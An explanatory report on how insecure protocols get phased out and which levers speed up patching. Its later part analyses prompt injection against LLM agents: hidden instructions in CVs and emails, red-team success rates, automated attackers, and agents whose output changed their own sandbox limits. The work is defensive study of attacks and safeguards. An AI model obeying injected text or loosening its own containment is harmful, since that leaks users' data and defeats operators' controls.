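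The pandemic delayed the cut-off by some months, and Mozilla had planned a button that would at first let users connect anyway (*It’s the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, 2020). By March 2021 all mainstream browsers had dropped both versions, but about 50% of web servers still accepted them, the same share as six months before. Browser makers had left it to server owners to remove TLS 1.0 from their servers. The 22% for December 2024 may overstate the later decline, because Kopriva's later percentages appear to use a broader base, which includes addresses with no working encryption.

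### When nobody can refuse

OPC UA is a protocol that industrial equipment uses to exchange data and commands. Its designers included encryption and logins from the start, both of which Modbus lacks. Germany's information security agency has reviewed the design and found it secure, so OPC UA should be a safe replacement for Modbus.

Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020), in *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, checked how operators had set it up. Every week from February to August 2020, they scanned the whole IPv4 internet for OPC UA systems and recorded which security options each one offered. If a server let them in without a login, they also listed the data and functions they could reach, without changing anything. The last scan found 1,114 servers, and 92% of them had a faulty configuration:

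- 24% offered no encryption or signatures at all.
- 25% offered nothing better than options that the standard had deprecated because they used SHA-1.
- About 35% offered good options, but used certificates too weak for them.
- Most of the rest encrypted properly but let anyone in without a login.

The 92% covers problems of very different severity. A server that encrypts its traffic with an outdated certificate is much safer than one that is open to strangers. The more worrying number is that 44% of all servers let anyone read and write data and run functions. At least 295 of these appeared to be production systems, and the writable values had names like "rSetFillLevel". (None of the functions had a name that suggested it would directly move a machine.)

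The share of faulty servers stayed between 91% and 94% for all seven months. About half of the 4,296 certificates collected used SHA-1 and had creation dates after OPC UA deprecated it in 2017, so operators were still setting up new systems with SHA-1. Of the 84 certificate renewals observed, only seven replaced SHA-1 with a newer method, and one went from the newer method back to SHA-1.

SHA-1 thus gives two curves for the same weakness at about the same time.

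| | Websites | OPC UA servers |
|---|---|---|
| End of SHA-1 on paper | 2016 for issuing, 2017 for trust | 2017 |
| Who signs the certificates | issuers that browser makers can exclude | the operators themselves, in 99% of cases |
| What happens to an unsafe certificate | the browser rejects it | the software generally doesn't check |
| Result | 0.09% of Firefox connections by about the end of 2016 | 70% of servers still offered SHA-1 options in August 2020 |

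The web figure measures use and the OPC UA figure measures support, so they aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison with the web is the 25% of OPC UA servers that offered encryption but had no option better than SHA-1, which still leaves a very large gap. The long life of industrial equipment explains some of the gap, but not why people were still creating new SHA-1 certificates, which would have been useless on the web, three years after the deprecation.

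The researchers found a single certificate from one manufacturer on 385 machines, so anyone who extracted the secret key from one machine could impersonate all the others. They told the manufacturer in April 2020. It said that distributors and operators weren't reading the manual, and in June it sent security information to all its customers. Three months later, nothing had changed on the affected machines. The number of devices with shared certificates had risen from 263 in February to 387 in August, apparently because a distributor was still copying the same certificate onto new devices. The manufacturer could advise its customers, but it had no way to block insecure connections as a browser can.

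### Telnet and the network carriers

Telnet has no dominant client program whose maker could drop support for it. People log in to old routers and appliances with whatever program they have, and some devices offer no alternative to Telnet. The danger grew in January 2026, when a flaw in a common Telnet server program became public. The flaw, present since 2015, let an attacker become the machine's administrator without a password. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability affecting GNU Inetutils Telnetd* (2026) warned particularly about systems that keep Telnet for "legacy or embedded use".

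GreyNoise, a company that records scanning and attacks across the internet, reports in *2026-01-14* (2026) that six days before the announcement, Telnet traffic fell from about 74,000 sessions in one hour to 22,000 in the next and 11,000 in the one after, where it stayed. One plausible explanation is that one or more large North American network carriers began to block the port that Telnet uses. If so, carriers were able to refuse Telnet traffic, and at least one did so about 30 years after SSH appeared.

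Shadowserver still counted about 800,000 exposed Telnet servers after the collapse. Blocking by carriers would cut a server off only from traffic that crosses their networks, and almost half of the exposed servers were in Asia.

### A testable claim

These cases suggest that an insecure design stays in use for years after its weakness becomes public, and that its use ends on a predictable date only if someone both sides depend on can refuse it. Later evidence could prove this wrong.

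SSL 3.0 is a partial exception. Google removed Chrome's fallback to it five weeks after the POODLE attack, and the other main browser makers followed within a year. They could act fast because few sites needed it. SHA-1 and TLS 1.0 fit the claim better. The cut-off came about 12 years after the first public attack on SHA-1 and about 9 years after the first on TLS 1.0.

The strongest evidence that an insecure method can decline before software refuses to support it comes from RC4, an old encryption method that many TLS connections once used. Kotzias and colleagues found that its share of connections fell from 60% in August 2013 to almost zero in March 2018, and that the decline began on servers about 18 months before browser makers removed it. Server operators switched without being forced because most visitors' browsers already supported something better, so the change cut off hardly anyone.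 Refusal therefore seems to matter most for the last few percent of connections, where somebody has to be cut off. Even so, the decline took years, and in May 2018, 1.3 million servers would still select RC4 if a browser offered it.

The claim would be wrong if use of a common insecure design fell to a few percent of deployments within a year or two even though no one was able to refuse it. The claim would also be doubtful if people kept using an old design after all the main vendors had jointly refused it.

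A few companies make most of the applications that connect to MCP servers, and they could do what the browser makers did by rejecting any server that follows an outdated revision of the standard or has no authentication. Prompt injection is harder to phase out this way. When the browser makers announced the end of TLS 1.0, about 99% of Firefox's connections already used a newer version. Today's language models have no comparable replacement, so a vendor that refused every integration open to prompt injection would have to disable most of its own product.

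## What makes operators fix sooner?

Browser makers ended SHA-1 on the web by refusing to connect to sites that still used it. Most weaknesses have no gatekeeper like that, so anyone who wants operators to act has to notify them, cut off their connection, set a deadline, install the update for them, or deliver a fix faster. Researchers have tested some of these methods in controlled experiments, which are rare in security, so we can estimate how much those methods help.

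### Telling the operator

Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, patching had almost stopped. Durumeric and colleagues tested whether emailing operators would restart it. Their scan of 24 April 2014 found 588,686 vulnerable machines. They excluded printers, cameras and other embedded devices because many had no patch available. They also excluded machines at addresses registered to Amazon or to RIPE, the European address registry, because neither manages those machines directly. That left about 150,000 machines.

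A scan doesn't reveal who owns a machine, but a public register lists an email address for complaints about each block of internet addresses. The researchers found about 4,600 contacts this way and split them at random. Half got an email on 28 April with a list of their vulnerable machines and a link to a recovery guide. The other half got theirs on 7 May and served as a control group until then.

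| Time | Contacts told on 28 April | Contacts told on 7 May |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the first emails | 20.6% had begun patching | 10.8% |
| 8 days after the first emails | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| About two weeks after their own email | about 57% | about 57% |

After eight days, the share of contacts that had begun patching was 13 percentage points higher in the first group than in the other, a relative increase of 47%. The experiment couldn't measure how many would never have acted without an email, because by then everybody was getting one.

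The percentages also make the response look bigger than it was. A contact counted as having begun patching once it had patched a single machine, and the average contact had more than 30. The 24-hour figures could come from as few as 730 patched machines, or half a percent of the total. That would explain how so many contacts could react in May while the share of vulnerable websites barely changed.

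All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed and had acted on it, so ignorance of the flaw doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. The most common explanations for the machines that were still vulnerable were that the operators didn't control them directly or that their own scans had missed them. The useful part of the email for these operators was the list of addresses, though they were a tiny group and probably more motivated than most.

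Other trials have mostly been less encouraging. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested which features of a message matter most by notifying thousands of parties of security problems in their networks. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) says repair rates in earlier randomised trials ranged from "modest to abysmal", whether the message came by email, through a national response team, over social networks or by phone.

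*Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) shows where the effect gets lost. The researchers sent 35,832 reports about flaws in web applications, and only 2,064 of them (5.8%) reached anyone. When an owner did read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. Multiplying the two gives

0.058 × 0.40 = 0.023

so about 23 of every 1,000 reports led to a repair. After a month, 74.5% of the applications were still exploitable. The other 25.5% is about ten times what the reports can account for, so most of the improvement would have happened anyway. The Heartbleed emails had a much easier time. They went to network operators, many of whom have staff to handle complaints, and only about 11% came back as undeliverable.

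The biggest apparent success in this field is a campaign that began in 2013 against misconfigured time servers, which attackers were using to flood other people's machines with traffic. The number of vulnerable servers fell by more than 92% in three months, but the campaign had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the drop came from its messages.

Forescout tried something similar for industrial equipment. It reported some exposed controllers made by Schneider Electric and Wago to CISA, then checked them again a year later. About half still had the same ports open. About 30% were no longer on the internet, and the remaining 20% had closed the industrial port but were still reachable in other ways. There was no control group here either, and controllers go offline for many reasons. In the data that Dodson and colleagues collected, between a third and 60% of devices were online for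 no more than a year. The 30% may therefore have gone offline even without the reports. The 20% that stayed online but closed the industrial port are better evidence that someone acted.

Owners seem more likely to fix a system after an attack than after a report, as they did after the Slapper worm and the Unitronics attacks of late 2023. According to Forescout, the number of exposed Unitronics controllers in Israel began to fall in early 2022, at the time of the first reported attacks there. In the United States it began to fall only at the end of 2023, when attackers reached American sites, although the warning had been public for almost two years.

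### Cutting off the connection

A broken internet connection is harder to ignore than an email. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with a European internet provider, on customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, the webcam and router malware. The provider quarantined some of these customers, blocking all but 41 approved sites, which included online banking and antivirus downloads. When they tried to visit any other page, they saw a notice about the infection and instructions for removing it. Customers could end the quarantine by filling in a form about what they had done, but the provider withdrew that option from repeat cases.

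| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not told | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine cut the share still infected from 26% to 8%. The email made no measurable difference, although groups of 40 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

Most devices recovered without anyone being told, probably because Mirai doesn't survive a restart. A restarted device is still vulnerable, and in the laboratory such devices were reinfected within minutes. Yet when the researchers followed 97 customers from an earlier round of quarantines for five months, only 5% had another infection, which they couldn't explain. Many customers had run antivirus software on their computers, which has no effect on a device such as a webcam. The trial is therefore good evidence that quarantine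 gets customers to act, but weaker evidence that they fix the underlying vulnerability.

*Tell Me You Fixed It* measured vulnerable devices instead of infected ones. It covers 1,688 customers whose equipment answered certain network requests from strangers. Attackers can exploit such equipment to flood third parties with traffic. Because the harm falls on others, the customers had little selfish reason to act. The provider could quarantine only some of them, emailed others, and did nothing about the rest. Assignment to the three groups was close to random.

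Of the quarantined customers, 87% stopped being vulnerable, compared with 75% of those who got only an email and 53% of those who heard nothing. The 53% is too high because it includes devices that were only briefly visible, such as a laptop taken to a friend's house. Nearly 30% of the customers who heard nothing appeared in the data only once, compared with less than 1% of those who were notified. The true effects of quarantine and email are therefore probably larger.

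Oddly, emails worked here but not against Mirai. One possible reason is that an ordinary restart removes Mirai even without an email, whereas an open service stays open until somebody changes a setting.

The quarantine worked even though customers could release themselves with the online form. Two thirds did so, and 86% of those had fixed the problem. But 16% of the customers who were contacted refused to fix it because they would have had to change how they used the device. Operators of mail assistants are likely to object for the same reason. Another 11% of the customers contacted complained about the disruption.

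Complaints like these are one reason few providers may want to use quarantine. The provider has to answer the angry phone calls, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. In their paper on Mirai, Çetin and colleagues expect these weak incentives to make quarantine hard to scale up.

### Setting a deadline

When CISA created the KEV catalogue in 2021, it ordered US federal agencies to patch the listed flaws by set dates. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA didn't penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A compliance rate for the whole government is hard to find. Even a high rate wouldn't show how much the deadlines helped, because the order applied to all the agencies at once, leaving no others to compare them with.

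On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off low-risk ones. Risk depends on whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control it gives (FedRAMP, 2026). The deadlines are 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next scheduled upgrade for the least urgent flaws, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. CISA linked the change to AI, which it said was increasing the number of known flaws and leaving less time to fix them (Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*).

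Three days is very fast, given that Qualys's customers still had most findings open a week after the KEV listing.

The evidence that attackers have sped up is more mixed than CISA's reasoning suggests. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of AI in vulnerability research, found no such trend in the median time from publication to a KEV listing, which has been between 2 and 5 days every year since 2022. Both results can be right, because *SoK* counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, while Garrity also included old flaws that attackers first used much later. No deadline would help with the 23% of Garrity's flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication.

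FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules compulsory by 7 December 2026. A cloud vendor that ignores them presumably risks losing its government customers, which is a stronger threat than agencies faced under the old directive. The rules could speed up repairs to hosted AI assistants, at least for individual flaws like EchoLeak. But a 14-day deadline probably can't apply to prompt injection in general, because it has no patch.

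### Installing the update for them

Automatic updates don't require the operator to read an email or meet a deadline. The best comparison, reported by Lbath and colleagues, is a 2015 study by Nappa and colleagues of 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Silent updates fixed half of the machines in 27 days, while updates that users had to install took 41 days.

That is a third faster, a smaller gain than one might expect from a system that needs no human decision. Some delay is unavoidable, because an update can't reach a computer that is switched off, and many programs keep running the old version until someone restarts them. The same faulty code can also be in several programs on one machine, each with its own updater. The comparison also wasn't randomised, so the two kinds of software may differ in other ways, such as how often people use them.

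Companies often turn off automatic updates so they can test each patch first. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of company computers in which a patch for ordinary desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

As a compromise, software developers can use a tool that detects security updates to the libraries they use, prepares each change, and asks them to approve it. In one study cited in the same survey, developers accepted 65% of these proposals, and 3% of the updates stopped the software from building. The fear that a hasty patch will break something is therefore reasonable but usually wrong.

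When the vendor hosts the system, the operator adds no delay to a fix, as with EchoLeak. All of the delay is then the vendor's, so how fast vendors can write repairs matters more.

### Repairs written by AI

By October 2025, AI systems could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help, according to Lbath and colleagues. The number of newly published vulnerabilities more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. These changes might also have led operators to fix flaws sooner.

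Overall, vendors haven't become faster at fixing flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, reports flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each one. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It was 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

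The steady median may reflect deadlines more than AI. It has stayed just under the 120-day limit for a decade, as it would if vendors planned their releases around the limit. A vendor that can now write a patch in an afternoon still has to test it, and may release it on the old schedule. The median also covers only the flaws that vendors fixed, so it would not show an increase in unfixed ones.

Developers of Google's Chrome browser took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2020–2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, they took 16 to 26 days. This is evidence of faster repair, but a person may still have written the patch for a flaw that AI found. Reports from AI systems might also be clearer, or concern flaws that are easier to fix.

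Many other reports get no fix at all, especially when they arrive in large numbers.

| Programme | How it sent reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google's AI agent) | selected | 82 of 87 (94%) |
| Project Zero (Google's human researchers, 2019–2021) | selected | 351 of 376 (93%) |
| Patch the Planet (the security firm Trail of Bits) | in bulk | 506 of 2,118 (24%) |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | in bulk | 464 of 1,871 (25%) |
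| Anthropic, sent directly | in bulk | 165 of 3,216 (5%) |
| syzbot (automated testing of Linux without a language model) | in bulk | 2,168 of 8,387 (26%) within 90 days |

These counts, all from Lbath and colleagues, aren't strictly comparable because the programmes looked at different software, some reports were more serious than others, and maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest ones. Still, syzbot's reports from 2019 to 2023 fared about as well as the best of the recent bulk reports, so the low rates are not unique to AI. Someone has to read and check each report and take responsibility for changing the code, and a large increase in reports doesn't bring more people to do that work.

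Sending a finished patch may help. In one programme, maintainers merged 69% of the patches that AI had written and people had reviewed. AI also seems to help more when a company uses it on its own code. Three vendors that did so shipped many times more fixes than before.

*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) identified 469 security advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs that a coding agent had been involved in the fix. GitHub took an average of 22 days to review these, compared with 19 for other advisories from the same months, a difference small enough to be chance. Because this is the time GitHub took to review the advisory, not the time anyone took to write the patch, it is weak evidence about repair speed. But it does not support the idea that AI has sped up the whole process.

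AI may temporarily make things worse for operators. Verizon found that firms were already falling behind on patching in 2025. If the number of published flaws has doubled since then, the backlog of patches has probably grown too.

### Which levers work best?

The experiments measured different things, but a rough common scale is possible. Let S₁ be the share still vulnerable among operators who were subject to a lever, and S₀ the share among those who weren't, at the same time. If repair rates are constant, the lever multiplied the rate by

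r = ln S₁ / ln S₀

For the quarantine of Mirai customers, r = ln 0.08 / ln 0.26 = 1.9, so quarantine nearly doubled the repair rate. Where the data instead give the time taken to fix half the machines, r is the longer time divided by the shorter. Real repair rates are not constant, so r is useful only for ranking the interventions.

| Lever | With it | Without it | r | Needs an identifiable owner? |
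|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, open services | 13.4% still vulnerable | 46.8% | 2.6 | yes |
| Quarantine, Mirai | 8% still infected | 26% | 1.9 | yes |
| Provider's email, open services | 24.9% still vulnerable | 46.8% | 1.8 | yes |
| Email to network contacts, Heartbleed | 60.5% of contacts had patched nothing | 73.2% | 1.6 | yes |
| Automatic updates | half fixed in 27 days | 41 days | 1.5 | no |
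| Email to website owners | 74.5% still exploitable | about 77% | about 1.1 | yes |
| Provider's email, Mirai | 23% still infected | 26% | about 1 | yes |
| AI-written repairs | no clear change in vendors' time to fix | | about 1 | no |
| Government deadlines | unknown | | unknown | yes |

(The 77% for website owners adds back the 2.3% of reports that led to a repair. It assumes that none of those owners would have acted otherwise, so 1.1 is probably generous.)

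Quarantine ranks first, but automatic updates are arguably more valuable than their rank suggests. They reach owners who would never read a notice, and those owners have many of the machines that remain unfixed after the repair rate levels off. Automatic updates also cost very little per machine, whereas each quarantine can lead to a phone call.

Most ways of getting operators to fix sooner require someone to know who the operators are and how to reach them. Internet providers have their customers' addresses, and CISA knows which agencies it supervises. The researchers who wrote to website owners mostly had to guess, and 94% of their reports reached nobody. The vendor of a hosted AI assistant also knows every customer, and it can restrict what the assistant does. Nobody has a comparable list of the people who run their own MCP servers. The nearest thing is probably the billing records of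 the companies that sell access to the models. Those companies could in principle suspend an unsafe integration, much as an internet provider quarantines a household, but like the provider, they would be cutting off paying customers.

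## Can prompt injection be fixed, or only contained?

Prompt injection has no patch, and the systems open to it have no safer replacement, because the weakness comes from the way language models read text. Vendors and operators can make attacks fail more often or limit the damage when one succeeds.

### Why a model can't separate orders from data

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats.

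The mail assistant's sequence contains its developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email. Developers mark where each part begins, and model suppliers train their models to give the developer's instructions more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing guarantees that they influence the prediction more than a sentence in the email does.

SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command where a website expects data, looks like the same problem. Programmers prevent it with a parameterised query, which leaves a gap for the data. A website that looks up customers by name might use this one:

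SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?

The website sends the name separately, and the database only compares it with the names on file. This stops every attack through that gap, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database processes commands and values differently, so engineers could enforce the separation, but a model processes all of its text the same way. One of David C's examples is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence telling the model to approve the application. The developer can't withhold the CV from the model, because the model has to read it to score it.

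Users also sometimes want an assistant to treat the content it reads as instructions. For example, an employee may ask it to do whatever a colleague's email requests.

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks a language model will always carry some risk. An organisation that can't tolerate the risk may need to do the job without a language model.

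SQL injection has a complete fix, but its history is still discouraging. According to David C, people first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made it rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. That took about 20 years in all.

### Training the model to resist

Suppliers can train a model on attacks and reward it for ignoring them. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that invents injections. In OpenAI's internal tests, 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model.

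That is an 18-fold improvement in a few months. However, GPT-Red also produced the tests, so Astra may have been tested on attacks much like those it was trained against.

Training on more attacks doesn't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that neither had been trained on.

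The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst test, attackers hijacked 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. That gap could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers' explanation is that once an attack tool finds a good trick, it keeps rewording it, so thousands of attacks may contain only a few ideas.

The same team built PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who could rewrite their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen for being vulnerable.

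Standard training can teach an agent to abandon a task whenever something looks suspicious, but one PIPETTE-trained model completed 65% of tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 62% before. Training therefore reduces the number of successful attacks with little loss of usefulness, but it doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail.

### How resistant are the leading models?

The most useful public comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs competitions to hijack AI agents. It collected about 1,800 of the attacks that worked on several models and replayed them against newer models as they wrote code, used tools and operated a computer through its screen. The attacks try to steal or destroy data, take over systems or move money.

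| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The two GPT figures come from OpenAI, and the rest come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1. The test conditions differed slightly, as OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without their special filters against injection. Both companies have since released newer versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

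There is less evidence about Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have hijacked Gemini 4 Carbon. That result shows the model isn't immune, but the lack of other known successes could mean either that it is very resistant or that few people have tested it.

These percentages depend heavily on which attacks are used. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier edition of the Gray Swan test. The later edition, with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, gave 4.8% for the same model.

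An attacker that learns makes a much bigger difference. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which it trained on 40 coding scenarios against older Claude models and then ran 200 times per scenario against the new ones. In the replayed test, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 for coding was 0.3% after 15 attempts. The strongest version of Shade succeeded in 57% of single attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios.

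Anthropic calls this test deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. The argument is weaker for a popular hosted assistant, because any subscriber can practise attacking it.

A separate filter screens for requests that could help someone hack computers and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It redirected about 64% of requests in the Shade test, and all the successful attacks were against the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. The filter may have removed the most dangerous attacks first, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have withstood them all. A safeguard against helping hackers had increased the risk from prompt injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

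### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

A filter can inspect text before the model reads it, or an action before the software carries it out. Anthropic uses both. Its "probes" check tool results for injected instructions, and another classifier can block dangerous tool calls.

Filters that look for known phrases are of little use because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Trained filters do better. In the hardest Shade test, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. But an attacker with 200 tries still nearly always got through. The number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked fell only from 38 to 36.

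The two filters together did best in a web browsing test of 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. They cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 2.6% to zero. But testers had developed these attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to get past the filters.

Filters also have a downside for the user when they work. Zorz notes that PromptGuard, a detection tool, throws out a suspicious email, so the assistant can't use the harmless parts either.

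### What a small failure rate means

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
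| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model becomes ten times more resistant to prompt injection, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is a real gain if each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but sending an email costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. VentureBeat reported a test of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, in which 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. The formula predicts a 79% chance of at least one success by the eighth attempt, but reaching that level in the test took about 200 attempts. Repeated attempts against one well-protected target may therefore succeed much less often than the table suggests.

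An attacker can also send one message to many people. If a message has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each of 100,000 mail assistants, it will hijack 100 on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But many of those assistants run on the same model, so the outcomes will probably cluster. Most messages would hijack none, and an occasional one would hijack thousands.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that none of these rates is a particular company's chance of a break-in. That chance also depends on how many people attack the company and what the agent can do.

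Even if all n independent attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), and a better attacker could exceed that. This upper limit is 0.27% for the 1,100 attempts in the browsing test and 0.05% for the 6,000 emails that failed to extract a secret from Irarrázaval's assistant. At a rate of 0.05%, an attacker who sent another 1,000 emails would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

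### Asking a person first

An agent can ask its user to approve each risky action. This could in principle stop any attack, if the user sees what is about to happen and refuses.

Much depends on who decides when an agent should ask for approval. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy that lists actions requiring approval, such as certain messages and purchases. In tests in simulated offices, full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and that model's rate of data leaks didn't improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

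These tests measured an agent's own mistakes rather than injection. The difference matters because the model has to notice that an action needs approval, and a hijacked model may fail to. Approval is a much stronger safeguard when separate software holds every outgoing message until the user has seen the recipient and the attachment.

An assistant that asks about every message interrupts its user and saves less time, and people who see the same question 40 times a day tend to stop reading it. Anthropic has made automatic vetting of actions the default in Claude Code, its programming agent. Users will prefer this to constant questions, but it relies on a classifier, which can be fooled, where a person might have checked the action.

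Poireault describes a compromise that Meta calls the "Rule of Two". An agent may have only two of the three properties of Willison's lethal trifecta in any session, unless a human approves more. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, considers the rule a helpful way to limit damage but not a complete defence.

### Limiting what the agent can do after reading

The remaining approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and to build the rest of the system so that this does little harm. David C describes a simple version, taken from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. The mail assistant would then lose access to the company's files whenever it read mail from outside.

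CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is more elaborate and gives up less. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the latest contract to Anna, whose address is somewhere in the morning's mail.

1. A planning model sees the employee's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program: find Anna's address, find the contract, send the contract to the address.
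2. Another model reads the mail and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't search for anything or send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before sending the contract, the software checks a rule that somebody wrote in advance. The rule might forbid sending company files to an address found in an outsider's email unless the employee approves.

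In CaMeL, a hostile email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. Like the protection from a parameterised query, this guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker writes. But the email can still supply a false address, and unless someone has written a rule that blocks it, the contract goes to the attacker. CaMeL also can't stop the email from making a summary wrong.

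On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. That seven-point drop seems modest. It is probably larger for vague requests such as "deal with my inbox", where the planning model would have to write the program before anyone knows what the mail contains. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described several simpler designs later in 2025. In one, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never reads the result. In another, a separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as a number. The recruiter's system could use the second design. A dishonest CV might still get a high score, but it couldn't change another candidate's score or make the system send an email.

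The restrictions have to be ones the agent can't change. Fogel described attacks in which an agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In others, a list of pre-approved commands made the attack easier because it already included the commands the attacker needed.

### Do the experts disagree?

David C expects that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection the way parameterised queries stop SQL injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Fogel calls it an unsolved architectural problem. The papers on CaMeL and the simpler designs, however, say that these designs can already guarantee security for some tasks.

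Most of this disagreement goes away once we separate the model from the system around it. The pessimists argue that it will always be possible to fool a model. CaMeL's guarantees are based on that assumption, and David C recommends such designs in the same article. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, for their part, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's models can offer reliable guarantees.

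It is still disputed how much useful work an agent can do within a restricted design. AgentDojo suggests that it can do most of it, but the tasks tested are short and clearly stated. People buy general assistants partly because they don't want to specify every task in advance.

A more optimistic view, which The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 comes close to, is that training and filters may make successful attacks so rare that nobody needs a guarantee. In the Gray Swan test, attacks on Fable 5.1's tool use had a success rate of 0.0%, and a small firm with nothing worth stealing could reasonably accept that. But the same model family can look almost perfect against older attacks and fail more than half the time against a new one, so an operator can't tell from a low attack success rate how long it will last.

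### When is an agent integration remediated?

An agent integration is remediated if its model could obey every instruction in the untrusted text it reads without causing a harmful action or leak. This definition is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's current score on prompt injection tests.

An operator can check this without attacking anything:

1. List everything the agent reads that an outsider could have written, including web pages, shared files and tool results.
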